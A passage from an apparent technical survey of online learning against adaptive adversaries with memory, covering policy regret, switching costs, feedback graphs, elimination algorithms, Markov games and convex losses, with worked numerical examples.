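The weights are like areas on a dartboard that shrink after every round. The learner throws a new dart only when the spot it last hit no longer belongs to any action.

On any single round, the learner plays each action with the same probability as under Hedge. To see this, let $W_t(i)$ be the weight of action $i$ and $S_t$ the sum of all weights, and suppose that the learner plays $i$ in round $t$ with probability $W_t(i)/S_t$. It then plays $i$ and keeps it with probability $W_{t+1}(i)/S_t$. Summing over the actions, it keeps its current action with probability $S_{t+1}/S_t$. The probability of playing $i$ on the next round is therefore

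$$\frac{W_{t+1}(i)}{S_t} + \left(1-\frac{S_{t+1}}{S_t}\right)\frac{W_{t+1}(i)}{S_{t+1}} = \frac{W_{t+1}(i)}{S_{t+1}}.$$

The expected loss before switching costs is thus the same as for Hedge, whose standard regret bound is $(\ln k)/\eta + \eta T/8$. The learner redraws with probability at most $\eta$ per round, so switching adds at most $\eta T$ to the bound. With the best learning rate, the total bound is about $2.12\sqrt{T\ln k}$. For two actions and a million rounds, this is about 1,770, and the learner switches at most 785 times on average. Under bandit feedback, the regret bound for EXP3 with blocks is about 40,000.

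The same trick fails for EXP3. Its loss estimates are right on average only if, given everything observed so far, the learner draws each action with the probability that EXP3 divides by. A learner that nearly always keeps its previous action doesn't meet this condition, so its estimates are biased.

Full information also lowers regret when the learner can make only a few switches. Cheng, Zhou and Ji (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs*, report Altschuler and Talwar's result for a full-information learner that may switch at most $S$ times. The minimax regret is about $(T\ln k)/S$ until $S$ reaches $\sqrt{T\ln k}$, after which more switches do not improve the rate. With two actions, a million rounds and 100 switches, the formula gives a regret of about 6,900, compared with 141,000 for bandit feedback.

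### Full information does not show other pasts

Against a general adversary with memory, full information does not restore the $\sqrt{T}$ rate. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove this by turning a bandit game with switching costs into a full-information game. Let $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots$ be the losses of the bandit game. In the new game, the first round has no loss, and from then on

$$f_t(x_{t-2}, x_{t-1}, x_t) = \ell_{t-1}(x_{t-1}) + \mathbf{1}[x_{t-1} \neq x_{t-2}],$$

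with no switching charge in round 2. Each round's loss is the loss and switching charge that the previous round would have brought in the bandit game. The current action $x_t$ has no effect on it, so the learner sees the same number for every action. That number is what a bandit learner would have seen one round earlier.

Any learner for this game could therefore play the bandit game with the same regret. No bandit learner can do better than $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors, so no learner with full information can do better here. The adversary needs a memory of only 2.

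The original proof used the unbounded random walk, but the reduction also works with the bounded losses of Dekel and colleagues. If the losses $\ell_t$ lie between 0 and 1, then $f_t$ lies between 0 and 2, and halving it brings it back to between 0 and 1. The lower bound remains of order $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\log T$.

A learner that switches rarely can still have high policy regret against an opponent with bounded memory, as shrinking dartboard shows. Suppose the loss is 0.5 if the learner played action 1 on the previous round and 1 if it played action 2. The learner sees equal losses for both current actions, so their weights stay equal and each redraw picks either action with equal probability. It redraws about half as often while playing action 1, so it spends two thirds of the game on that action. Over a million rounds, with the learning rate used above, it switches about 260 times, yet its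 policy regret is about 167,000. Mini-batching works because, besides switching rarely, it attributes each block's total loss to the action the learner held throughout that block.

### Closing the gap for memory 1

The reduction needs a memory of 2 because the switching charge arrives a round late and depends on the two previous actions. For full information and a memory of 1, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues could say only that the rate lies between $\sqrt{T}$ and $T^{2/3}$. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, settled the question by delaying the loss but not the charge:

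$$f_t(x_{t-1}, x_t) = \ell_{t-1}(x_{t-1}) + \mathbf{1}[x_t \neq x_{t-1}].$$

The current action now matters, but only through a charge that the learner knows in advance. Suppose the learner plays action 1 twice and then action 2 twice. Full information then shows it the following losses in the two games:

| Round | Action played | Memory 2: either action | Memory 1: action 1 | Memory 1: action 2 |
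|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| 2 | 1 | $\ell_1(1)$ | $\ell_1(1)$ | $\ell_1(1)+1$ |
| 3 | 2 | $\ell_2(1)$ | $\ell_2(1)$ | $\ell_2(1)+1$ |
| 4 | 2 | $\ell_3(2)+1$ | $\ell_3(2)+1$ | $\ell_3(2)$ |

In both games, the learner gets only one new number per round, the bandit loss of its previous action. Feng and Loh use two actions and the bounded losses of Dekel and colleagues, and prove that in a game of $T+1$ rounds with $T > 10$, the adversary can force policy regret of at least

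$$\frac{T^{2/3}}{500\log_2 T}.$$

Like the bandit lower bound, this describes growth in very long games: for a million rounds, it is only about 1.

The rates are now known for every combination of adversary and feedback in the following table, which treats $k$ and $m$ as fixed and omits logarithmic factors:

| Adversary | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
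| Oblivious with switching costs | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Memory 1 | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Memory $m \ge 2$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Unrestricted adaptive | $T$ | $T$ |

The type of feedback changes the exponent only for switching costs. With switching costs, the learner already knows how its past actions affect its loss, so once it sees the losses $\ell_t$, it can calculate the loss of any other sequence of actions. An investor whose trades move tomorrow's prices can't do this, because she can't tell from today's prices what they would have been if she had held another stock yesterday.

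### Feedback graphs

Many problems lie between bandit feedback and full information. When a bank offers a customer one credit card, for example, it also learns something about the demand for similar cards. A feedback graph represents this with a vertex for each action and an edge between two actions if playing either one also reveals the other's loss. If every action also reveals its own loss, bandit feedback is a graph with no edges, and full information is a complete graph, with an edge between every pair of actions.

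Against an oblivious adversary and without switching costs, such a graph affects how regret depends on the number of actions, but not the exponent of $T$. Regret grows as $\sqrt{\alpha(G)T}$ up to logarithmic factors, where the independence number $\alpha(G)$ is the size of the largest set of actions with no edges between them.

*Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* proves that, with switching costs, an adversary can force regret of order $T^{2/3}/\log T$ on every feedback graph that is not complete. With 100 actions, removing just one of the complete graph's 4,950 edges raises the exponent of $T$ from 1/2 to 2/3.

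The adversary picks two actions, neither of which reveals the other's loss, and bases their losses on the multi-scale random walk, making one slightly better than the other. It gives every other action a loss of 1. The learner can compare the two actions by switching between them or by playing a third action that reveals both losses. But the third action's loss is about 0.5 higher than either of theirs, so using it adds about as much to the learner's regret as a switch.

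For the argument to work, each action's loss needs its own independent noise in addition to the fixed gap $\epsilon$ between the two losses, because otherwise a single look at both would reveal the better action. With this noise, a look gives only one noisy measurement of the gap. The learner then needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ looks or switches, and the balance that led to $T^{2/3}$ under bandit feedback applies again.

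Feng and Loh had proved the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound for graphs in which some pair of actions has no common observer, meaning that no single action reveals both losses. They left open the case where every pair has a common observer. The later result covers this case too, provided the graph is undirected and every action reveals its own loss.

More edges can still reduce the dependence on the number of actions. The best algorithm in *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* has regret of order $\gamma(G)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors. The domination number $\gamma(G)$ is the size of the smallest set of actions that together reveal every loss. It is never larger than the independence number $\alpha(G)$ and can be much smaller. In a star graph with $k$ actions, the central action reveals all losses, while each outer action reveals only its own loss and the central action's, so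 $\gamma(G) = 1$ and $\alpha(G) = k-1$.

For a star graph, the algorithm learns only while it plays the central action $r$, ignoring feedback from the outer actions. It draws an action for each block and sets the block's length in proportion to the current probability of drawing $r$, $p(r)$. If it draws one outer action while playing another, it keeps playing the current one, so every switch is to or from $r$. When $r$ is a poor action, the algorithm rarely draws it and leaves it quickly.

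The block length also limits the rate of switching. In a block of $p(r)\tau$ rounds, the algorithm moves to or from $r$ at most about $2p(r)$ times, which is $2/\tau$ times per round regardless of $p(r)$. With $\tau$ of order $T^{1/3}$, it makes at most order $T^{2/3}$ switches. For other graphs, the algorithm first finds a small set of actions that reveals all losses and then treats the graph as a collection of stars.

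For graphs made of separate stars, the adversary can force regret of order $\gamma(G)^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\log T$. It picks one outer action from each star, gives these actions the random-walk losses and sets every other loss to 1. No action reveals two of the chosen losses, so the learner must investigate each star separately. *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* leaves a matching lower bound for general graphs to future work.

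Some problems offer even less feedback than a bandit. In the revealing-action game, the learner sees the losses of all actions when it plays one particular action and sees nothing otherwise. The regret rate is $T^{2/3}$ even against an oblivious adversary, because each play of the revealing action can add a constant amount to the regret. Feng and Loh show that switching costs do not worsen this rate. Their learner plays the revealing action on randomly chosen rounds and reconsiders its main action only after those rounds. For adversaries with memory, they show only that the rate lies between $T^{2/3}$ and $T^{3/4}$.

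### A budget of extra observations

Cheng and colleagues let the learner choose what else to observe. In addition to the loss of the action it plays, it may look up $B$ further losses during the game, on any rounds and for any actions. A company that serves customers with one machine-learning model, for instance, could run the same jobs on other models to see how they would have done. Against an oblivious adversary with switching costs, the minimax regret, up to logarithmic factors, is

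$$\begin{cases} k^{1/3}T^{2/3} & \text{if } B \text{ is at most of order } k^{1/3}T^{2/3},\\[2pt] T\sqrt{k/B} & \text{if } B \text{ is larger.}\end{cases}$$

With two actions and a million rounds, the threshold is about 12,600 extra observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. The formula gives regret of about 12,600 up to that threshold, about 6,300 with 50,000 extra observations, and about 1,400 with a million, which is full information.

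The first few thousand extra observations don't improve the rate because the learner is already paying for about as many comparisons by switching. For a learner that makes $S$ switches on average, the proof gives a lower bound of roughly

$$\frac{\epsilon T}{2} - C\,\frac{\epsilon^2T}{\sqrt{k}}\left(\sqrt{S}+\sqrt{B}\right) + S,$$

where $C$ contains constants and logarithms. Switches and extra observations reduce regret in the same way, but only switches add to it. Without extra observations, the best learner makes about $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ switches. A smaller budget $B$ therefore adds little to what it learns, while a much larger one supplies most of its information. As with feedback graphs, the losses in the proof have independent noise for each action.

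Cheng and colleagues also study a learner that gets no automatic feedback but may observe $B$ losses in total, including those of actions it doesn't play. Its regret is of order $T\sqrt{k/B}$ for every budget of at least $k$ observations, the same as without switching costs. With $B = T$, the learner sees as many losses as under bandit feedback, one per round, but its regret is of order $\sqrt{kT}$ instead of $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The higher regret under bandit feedback with switching costs therefore comes from having to play an action to observe its loss, rather than from seeing too few losses.

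One of their algorithms achieves this with the shrinking dartboard method. For $B = T$, it observes one action per round, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the action it plays, and multiplies the observed loss by $k$ to estimate that action's loss. These estimates stay unbiased even if the learner plays one action for a long time, whereas under bandit feedback bias makes the method fail. Adding the switches to the standard regret bound for exponential weights gives about $2\sqrt{(k/2+1)\,T\ln k}$, or roughly 2,400 for two actions and a million rounds.

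With smaller budgets, the algorithm divides the game into blocks and makes its observations on one random round in each. A learner with bandit feedback can do the same, and it needs to see its own loss on only about $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ rounds to reach its best possible rate.

### Seeing the losses of other pasts

Extra observations of this kind cannot improve the $T^{2/3}$ rate against a general adversary with memory, since even full information does not improve it. The learner would need to see, for each action $y$, the loss it would have had in round $t$ if it had played $y$ all along, $g_t(y) = f_t(y, \dots, y)$.

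If the learner saw $g_t(y)$ for every action on every round, it could run shrinking dartboard on these losses. Its actual loss equals $g_t(X_t)$ unless it has switched recently, and each switch affects at most $m$ rounds. The policy regret is therefore at most $(\ln k)/\eta + \eta T/8 + m\eta T$. With the best learning rate, this is $2\sqrt{(m+1/8)\,T\ln k}$. For two actions, a million rounds and a memory of 10, the bound is about 5,300, compared with about 87,000 for mini-batched EXP3 with the best block length.

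*Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* considers a partial version, in which a learner that has repeated one action long enough also sees $g_t$ for the neighboring actions in a graph. The motivating example is a doctor who gives similar patients different treatments, so each patient's outcome indicates how the other treatment might have worked. The algorithm repeats each action for at least $m$ rounds, so it must know $m$ or an upper bound on it. Its policy regret is of order $(m\gamma(G))^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors. If the graph is not complete, no algorithm can improve the exponent, because switching costs are a special case of memory and already force $T^{2/3}$ regret on every such graph.

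## Conditions under which √T is attainable again

Seeing more losses restores the $\sqrt{T}$ rate only if the learner can work out the losses that other past action sequences would have produced. Otherwise, the adversary must have less freedom than the $T^{2/3}$ lower bounds allow. In those bounds, the losses follow a random walk, so a learner that stays on one action learns nothing about which action is better. The adversary may also change its loss functions from round to round, and its response may change sharply when the learner changes its actions only slightly. Removing one of these freedoms can be enough to restore $\sqrt{T}$, though the learner must then know something about the adversary in advance.

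### Independent losses

If the adversary draws each action's losses independently on each round from a fixed distribution, and still adds a loss of 1 for each switch, the learner can estimate an action's average loss by playing it repeatedly. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.01, playing each of two actions for 40,000 rounds was enough to find the better one. But with a gap of 0.5, the same plan would add 20,000 to the regret, and the learner doesn't know the gap beforehand.

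Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues solve this with an elimination algorithm whose stages grow quickly:

1. Start with all $k$ actions active. Stage $s$ lasts $T_s = T^{1-2^{-s}}$ rounds, or until the game ends.
2. Divide the stage equally among the active actions and play each in one unbroken run.
3. Compute each action's average loss over the stage. Drop every action whose average exceeds the lowest by more than $2C_s$, where the margin of error $C_s$ is of order $\sqrt{k/T_s}$, ignoring logarithms.
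4. Start the next stage with the remaining actions.

In a game of a million rounds, the first four stages last 1,000, 31,623, 177,828 and 421,697 rounds, and the fifth takes up the remaining 367,852. With two actions, the learner switches at most ten times.

The stage lengths make every stage about equally expensive. The first stage lasts only $\sqrt{T}$ rounds. Any action that survives stage $s-1$ is probably within $4C_{s-1}$ of the best, so stage $s$ adds regret of order

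$$\frac{T_s}{\sqrt{T_{s-1}}} = T^{\,1-2^{-s}-\frac12\left(1-2^{-(s-1)}\right)} = \sqrt{T}.$$

The number of stages is of order $\log\log T$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give the total regret as $O(\sqrt{T\log\log\log T})$ for a fixed number of actions. But their proof adds one term of this size for each stage, so the total should have an extra factor of $\log\log T$. This factor is about 2.6 for a million rounds and does not change the exponent of $T$.

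The following figures are for two actions with losses of 0 or 1 and averages near 1/2. They use a standard margin of error (Hoeffding's inequality) with a 5 percent chance that any estimate falls outside it:

| Gap between the actions | When the learner usually drops the worse one | Loss from playing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | after stage 1 | 150 |
| 0.1 | after stage 2 | 1,630 |
| 0.01 | after stage 3 or 4 | 1,050 to 3,160 |
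| 0.001 | never | 500 |

The learner must know $T$ and how quickly large deviations in the losses become unlikely. It knows the latter automatically if the losses lie between 0 and 1. Most importantly, the losses must actually be independent. Suppose instead that action 2 always loses 0.5, while action 1 loses 1 during its first run of 500 rounds and 0 from then on. The learner drops action 1 after the first stage and has a regret of about 500,000 by the end.

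### A reaction rule that never changes

Elimination also works against an opponent with memory if the opponent always reacts in the same way. Suppose the loss on every round is the same function $f(x_{t-m}, \dots, x_t)$ plus independent noise. Once the learner has repeated an action $y$ for $m$ rounds, each further loss is $f(y, \dots, y)$ plus noise, which is a fresh sample of the comparator's loss. The learner can therefore run the elimination algorithm and discard the first $m$ losses of each run. With two actions, a million rounds and a memory of 10, it discards at most 100 losses.

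*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies such opponents in a richer setting, Markov games, which are played in episodes of $H$ steps. At each step, both players see which of $S$ states the game is in and choose actions at the same time, the learner from $A$ options and the opponent from $B$. The learner receives a reward between 0 and 1, and the current state and both actions, together with chance, determine the next state. The learner's policy specifies its action for every state and step. Policies replace single actions here, $T$ counts episodes, and regret compares rewards instead of losses. One of the paper's examples is a government that learns to set tax rates while citizens respond, for instance by moving to places with generous rates.

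The opponent knows the learner's current policy when it chooses its own. Nguyen-Tang and Arora count that policy toward the memory length $m$, so an opponent with $m=1$ ignores all earlier episodes.

A short memory alone does not make these games easy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora construct an opponent that ignores the learner but changes its policy arbitrarily between episodes. The changes act like a hidden setting that the learner has to guess anew each time, and they can force regret of order $\sqrt{A^H T}$. With two actions and 20 steps per episode, $\sqrt{A^H T}$ stays above $T$ for about the first million episodes.

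They therefore require the opponent to be stationary, meaning that it responds to the learner's last $m$ policies by the same rule in every episode. If $m=1$, the learner could treat each policy as one arm of a bandit and get regret of order $H\sqrt{T|\Pi|}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies. But with two actions, ten states and five steps, there are $2^{50}$ policies, or about $10^{15}$. A stationary opponent can still force regret of order $\min\{T, A^{HS}\}$, because its responses to two policies that differ in a single state may be unrelated. The learner then has to try every policy, even if the opponent reveals its own policy after each episode.

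To avoid this, Nguyen-Tang and Arora assume that the opponent is also consistent. If two sequences of learner policies prescribe the same behavior at a given state and step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way at that state and step. When $m=1$, the learner then has to learn only one response for each step, state and action. In the example there are 100 such responses, compared with $10^{15}$ policies.

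Nguyen-Tang and Arora defend the assumption by arguing that a self-interested opponent would respond consistently, but an opponent that plans ahead may not. Suppose the opponent's first move determines which of two states comes next, and the learner changes its plan for only one of them. The opponent may now prefer a different first move, even though the learner's first step is unchanged. The assumption therefore fits an opponent that responds step by step better than one that optimizes over the whole episode. Small departures from consistency are less serious, because the regret bound grows by order $\zeta T$ if the log-probabilities of the opponent's actions may differ by up to $\zeta$ where consistency would make them equal.

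For $m=1$, their algorithm keeps a set of plausible models of the game and the opponent and plays the policy with the highest reward under any of them. Either the policy does well or the data rule out the model that favored it. The regret is at most of order

$$H^3S^2AB + \sqrt{H^5SA^2BT}$$

up to logarithms. With $B=2$ in the example above, this is about 550,000 over a million episodes, out of a possible total reward of 5 million, if one also ignores constants.

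This algorithm may change its policy in every episode, which is harmless only if the opponent forgets earlier episodes. For longer memories, Nguyen-Tang and Arora use elimination again, with stage lengths that follow the same pattern $T^{1-2^{-s}}$. In each stage, the learner goes through all $HSAB$ combinations of step, state and pair of actions. For each combination, the learner picks a policy likely to reach it, plays that policy for $m-1$ episodes while the opponent adjusts, and then collects data. At the end of the stage, the learner discards the policies that look clearly worse than the best. In the example with $m=10$, the adjustment takes 1,800 episodes per stage.

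Regret is again of order $\sqrt{T}$, plus a term for memory of order $(m-1)H^2SAB\log\log T$. The learner must know an upper bound on $m$. The $\sqrt{T}$ term grows as $1/\sqrt{d^*}$, where $d^*$ is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches a state and action at a given step. If some state is reachable only once in 1,000 episodes, this factor is about 32. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence on $d^*$ is necessary but could not prove it. Their algorithms also search through all policies, which is impractical in all but small games.

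### Hidden states and epochs that can end early

Arora extends the $\sqrt{T}$ rate to games where neither player sees the state and each receives only private signals about it. The opponent's reaction rule is again fixed, and the result requires two further assumptions.

The first condition is that the opponent reacts smoothly. The opponent's observations imply a probability for each of the learner's possible next actions. If a change in the learner's recent policies shifts these probabilities, the opponent's own action probabilities may shift by at most $L$ times as much. To avoid a circular definition, Arora calculates these probabilities as if the opponent were following a fixed reference policy. The condition depends only on the learner's behavior at the current step, so it also excludes opponents that plan ahead. However, some condition of this kind is necessary, because without one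 a stationary opponent with bounded memory can make sublinear policy regret impossible, as in a counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang that Arora cites.

The second assumption is that the learner's signals are informative. If two candidate models of the game differ, the distributions they give for the learner's next $\kappa$ observations must differ by at least a fixed fraction of the difference between the models. Otherwise, the learner might need exponentially many episodes to tell the models apart.

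The algorithm divides the game into epochs and plays one policy in each:

1. Find the model that best fits all data so far, and keep every model that fits nearly as well.
2. Choose the policy and model that together promise the highest reward.
3. Play this policy for $m-1$ episodes and discard the data, so that the opponent's response settles.
4. Continue with the same policy for up to $2^e$ episodes in epoch $e$, and add the results to the data.
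5. After each of these episodes, compare the chosen model with the one that now fits best. If the chosen model fits much worse, end the epoch at once.

The early ending is essential because optimistic learners favor policies whose results are still uncertain, and with doubling epochs, one bad choice can last for nearly half the game. In a million-episode game, for example, the last epoch covers the final 475,714 episodes, ignoring the discarded ones. Arora proves that without the test, the algorithm has expected regret of at least $T/4$ in some game that satisfies all the assumptions. With the test, a model that predicts badly soon stops fitting the data, which limits the regret from each epoch.

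The resulting bound is

$$\widetilde{O}\left(H\sqrt{\bar\beta_T\, d_E\, T} + mH\log T\right).$$

The Eluder dimension $d_E$ measures, roughly, how many policies the learner might try in a row before their results determine the rest, and $\bar\beta_T$ grows with the number of distinguishable models. The second term comes from the adjustment period at the start of each scheduled epoch. Memory also affects the first term, because $\bar\beta_T$ contains a multiple of $m$. Every early ending requires another adjustment period, so when $m$ is large, the algorithm uses a stricter evidence threshold for ending an epoch early. The first term therefore grows as $\sqrt{m}$ when $m$ is very large.

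Arora also proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{d_E T}$ by writing an ordinary bandit problem as a two-step game. The learner's first action leads to one of $d$ states, where it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, or slightly more in the best state. The opponent has only one possible action, and the signals reveal the state completely. The learner still has to find the best of $d$ options by trial, so its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$, or about 3,200 for ten options and a million episodes. The upper and lower bounds match in $T$ and $d_E$, but Arora leaves open the best dependence on $H$ and $m$.

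The learner doesn't need to know $T$, but it must know $m$ and have a set of models that includes the true one. Every model must also give each possible sequence of observations and actions a probability above some fixed minimum. The bound doesn't cover computing time, and choosing the best policy is hard in such games even when the model is known. With longer adjustment periods, the algorithm also handles the fading memory described earlier.

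### Why both rates can be right

Arora's comparison with earlier work lists a rate of $T^{2/3}$ for mini-batching and $\sqrt{T}$ for the new algorithm, and describes the opponent in both cases as adaptive with memory $m$. The rates are consistent because the earlier opponent can change the loss function every round, whereas the rewards, transitions and reaction rule in the Markov games are fixed and each episode starts afresh. After the adjustment period, episodes played with the same policy are independent samples from the same distribution.

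A fixed reaction rule can impose a switching cost by penalizing the learner whenever its last two policies differ, but it cannot generate the random walk, which needs the level of losses to carry over from one round to later ones. Without the random walk, the learner can measure a policy by repeating it and needs few switches to find a good one.

These results do not cover an opponent whose rule stays fixed while the outside conditions that reward or hinder it change. Repeated trials of one policy then no longer measure the same quantity, and the learner again has to compare policies by switching between them.

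### Losses that combine recent values in a known way

The underlying losses may change arbitrarily and the $\sqrt{T}$ rate can still hold, if the learner knows how the past enters the loss. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2014), in *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions*, let the adversary fix a value $\ell_t(x)$ for every action and round before the game. The learner's loss is

$$f_t(x_{t-m}, \dots, x_t) = g\big(\ell_{t-m}(x_{t-m}), \dots, \ell_t(x_t)\big),$$

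where the learner knows the function $g$ but not the values. Under bandit feedback, the rate depends on $g$.

If $g$ is linear, the problem is easy. For example, suppose the loss is the average of the values of the last two actions, with a value of 0 before the game. If the learner sees a loss of 0.2 on round 1, its first action had a value of 0.4. If it then sees 0.5, its second action had a value of $2 \times 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.6$. The learner can recover the value of every action it plays in this way and pass these values to EXP3, as if there were no memory.

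Switching adds nothing to the loss, because each value counts in full whatever the learner plays next. If the weights add up to 1, the total loss differs from the sum of the values by at most $m$, and only because of the end of the game. For two actions, a million rounds and a memory of 10, the regret bound is about 3,100 plus 10, compared with 87,000 for mini-batching.

If the most recent $d$ values have no weight, the learner sees each value $d$ rounds late. Dekel and colleagues then run $d+1$ copies of EXP3 in turn, so that each copy receives the result of its last action before it acts again. For a delay of ten rounds, this raises the regret bound to about 10,300. In general, their bound is of order $\sqrt{mTk\ln k}$.

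The method needs exact weights and exact observations. In the two-round average, an error in one recovered value carries over, with alternating sign, to all later ones. If the older value has the larger weight, the error grows exponentially.

Dekel and colleagues show that the adversary can force regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, when the loss is the larger or the smaller of the last two values. Taking the larger makes a bad choice count twice, while taking the smaller cancels a bad choice that follows a good one. Neither function includes a switching cost, and the bound holds even if the learner sees the value $\ell_t(x_t)$ itself.

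The adversary uses the minimum to imitate a switching cost. It starts with a random walk like the one in the switching-cost proof and looks for pairs of rounds on which the walk is almost level. There it adds a small spike to one action's value on the first round and to the other's on the second. With a level of 0.5 and spikes of 0.1, the learner's loss on the second round is:

| Actions on the two rounds | Values | Minimum |
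|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, then 2 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1, then 2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, then 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

A learner that stays on one action meets one spike, which is removed by taking the minimum, while a learner that switches meets both spikes or neither. The adversary chooses the arrangement at random, so each switch on such a pair adds half a spike to the loss on average. The spikes are smaller than the steps of the random walk, so the learner can't reliably recognize one in time to avoid switching. For the maximum, the adversary puts both spikes on the same action. A learner that stays then has an even chance of avoiding them, while one that switches always meets one.

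In the linear case, the learner can attribute a separate share of the loss to each action, but with a minimum or maximum, one action's effect depends on the neighboring action. Dekel and colleagues leave open which functions allow √T regret in general. Another structure known to allow it is the tallying bandit, where an action's loss depends on how often the learner has played it recently.

### Convex losses and small steps

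If the learner chooses points in a convex set, it can move gradually instead of holding each choice for a block. Anava, Hazan and Mannor (2013), in *Online Convex Optimization Against Adversaries with Memory and Application to Statistical Arbitrage*, assume that the loss $f_t(x_{t-m}, \dots, x_t)$ is Lipschitz, so a small change in past points changes the loss only slightly. They also assume that the loss of a repeated point, $g_t(x) = f_t(x, \dots, x)$, is convex.

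These results also assume more feedback than full information provides. After each round, the learner sees the whole function $f_t$, so it can calculate $g_t(x)$ for every $x$. The adversary fixes all the functions before the game starts.

The learner chooses its next point by minimizing

$$\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t} g_s(x) + \mathcal{R}(x),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a fixed function that discourages sudden moves and $\eta$ is a small learning rate. Standard theory bounds the regret on the losses $g_t$ by order $1/\eta + \eta T$. The learner's actual loss differs from $g_t(x_t)$ because its last $m$ points were not quite the same. But it moves only about $\eta$ per round, so the point it played $j$ rounds ago is within about $j\eta$ of the current one. Over $m$ rounds, the Lipschitz condition limits the difference in loss to order $\eta m^{3/2}$.

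With $\eta$ of order $m^{-3/4}T^{-1/2}$, the policy regret is of order $m^{3/4}\sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds and a memory of 10, $\eta$ is about 0.0002, ignoring constants, so the learner moves about 0.002 over the 10 rounds the adversary remembers. For strongly convex losses, which curve upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola, Anava and colleagues reduce the regret to order $\log T$. Earlier block-based methods gave $T^{2/3}$ for convex losses and about $T^{1/3}$ for strongly convex ones.

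An investor who can hold any mixture of stocks meets the Lipschitz condition if her fees are proportional to the amount she trades. With a fixed commission, she pays the full fee for even the smallest trade, so small steps don't help. For losses with such fixed switching costs, Anava and colleagues extend the shrinking dartboard method from discrete actions to convex sets. The regret and the expected number of switches are both of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

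## Stronger comparators and opponents with their own goals

Most of the bounds so far compare the learner with a single repeated action or, in Markov games, a single fixed policy. This can be a poor standard. Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, give an example with two actions and an adversary that remembers only the learner's previous action. The loss is 1 if the learner repeats that action and 0 if it changes. Both constant actions lose $T-1$, so a learner that never changes has zero policy regret, even though it would lose nothing by alternating.

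Mini-batching does badly in this game because it holds each action for a whole block. With blocks of 47 rounds, the learner loses on at least 46 rounds of each full block, or about 978,000 times in a million. Low external regret gives a better result here. With the learner's past held fixed, one action would lose 1 on each round after the first and the other would lose 0, so the better constant action loses at most half the time. EXP3 therefore loses at most about 503,000 on average. (Malik and colleagues also give constant play an external regret of zero, but under the standard definition it is $T-1$, since the other action would have avoided the loss on every round.)

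### Comparators that switch or swap

One remedy is to let the comparator change its action up to $s$ times. Arora and colleagues showed in 2012 that mini-batching still works if the base algorithm has low external regret against such sequences. If this regret is at most $R(J)$ over $J$ blocks, policy regret is at most

$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + (s+1)\tau.$$

The only new term is $s\tau$. The comparator changes its action in at most $s$ blocks, and each of them can add at most $\tau$ to the regret. With EXP3.S, a version of EXP3 for switching comparators, the bound becomes

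$$(m+1)\,(7ks\ln(kT))^{1/3}\,T^{2/3} + O(T^{1/3}).$$

For two actions, a memory of 1 and a million rounds, the bound's main term is about 118,000 for a sequence with one switch and 253,000 for one with ten. Beyond about 600 switches, it exceeds a million, the most the learner can lose. The alternating sequence switches 999,999 times, so the bound is useless for it.

Another kind of comparator edits the learner's own sequence. Let $\phi$ be a rule that replaces each action with some action, possibly the same one. The edited sequence has an expected total loss of

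$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t\big(\phi(X_1),\dots,\phi(X_t)\big).$$

For a set $\Phi$ of such rules, Arora and colleagues define policy $\Phi$-regret as the learner's own expected loss minus the lowest $L(\phi)$ of any rule $\phi$ in $\Phi$.

If $\Phi$ contains only the rules that replace every action with a single fixed action, this is ordinary policy regret. For internal regret, $\Phi$ contains the rules that replace one action with another and leave the rest unchanged, and for swap regret it contains every rule.

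Suppose there are three actions, and the loss is 0 when the learner moves from action 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1, and 1 otherwise. A learner that alternates between 1 and 3 has loss 1 on every round. Any constant action would also have loss 1 on every round, so the learner's ordinary policy regret is zero. But replacing every 3 with a 2 would have reduced the loss to 0 on every round after the first, so its internal policy regret is $T-1$.

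Mini-batching gives the same bound for policy $\Phi$-regret as for constant comparators, except that $R$ now bounds the base algorithm's ordinary $\Phi$-regret. Arora and colleagues omit the proof, but the proof for constant comparators still works. Applying a rule $\phi$ to a block that repeats one action gives another block that repeats one action, so the adversary still forgets the previous block after $m$ rounds.

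A replacement rule cannot add a change of action where the learner made none. In the two-action game at the start of this section, constant play stays constant under every rule, so even its swap policy regret is zero.

### The best sequence of all

Complete policy regret compares the learner with the best of all $k^T$ action sequences. This is also the standard in reinforcement learning when the goal is to maximize total reward.

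No learner can meet this standard against an arbitrary adversary, even one without memory. In the earlier game, a coin toss decides which of two actions loses 1 each round. Every learner loses $T/2$ on average, even with full information, while the best sequence of actions loses nothing. Malik and colleagues therefore require the loss function to stay the same from round to round.

Learning is then possible, but it can take time exponential in the memory length $m$. Suppose every action loses 1, except that action 1 loses 0 when the previous $m$ actions match a secret code. With two actions and a memory of 20, there are about a million codes, and the learner needs on the order of a million rounds to find the right one. A comparator that repeats the code followed by action 1 avoids a loss at least once every 21 rounds.

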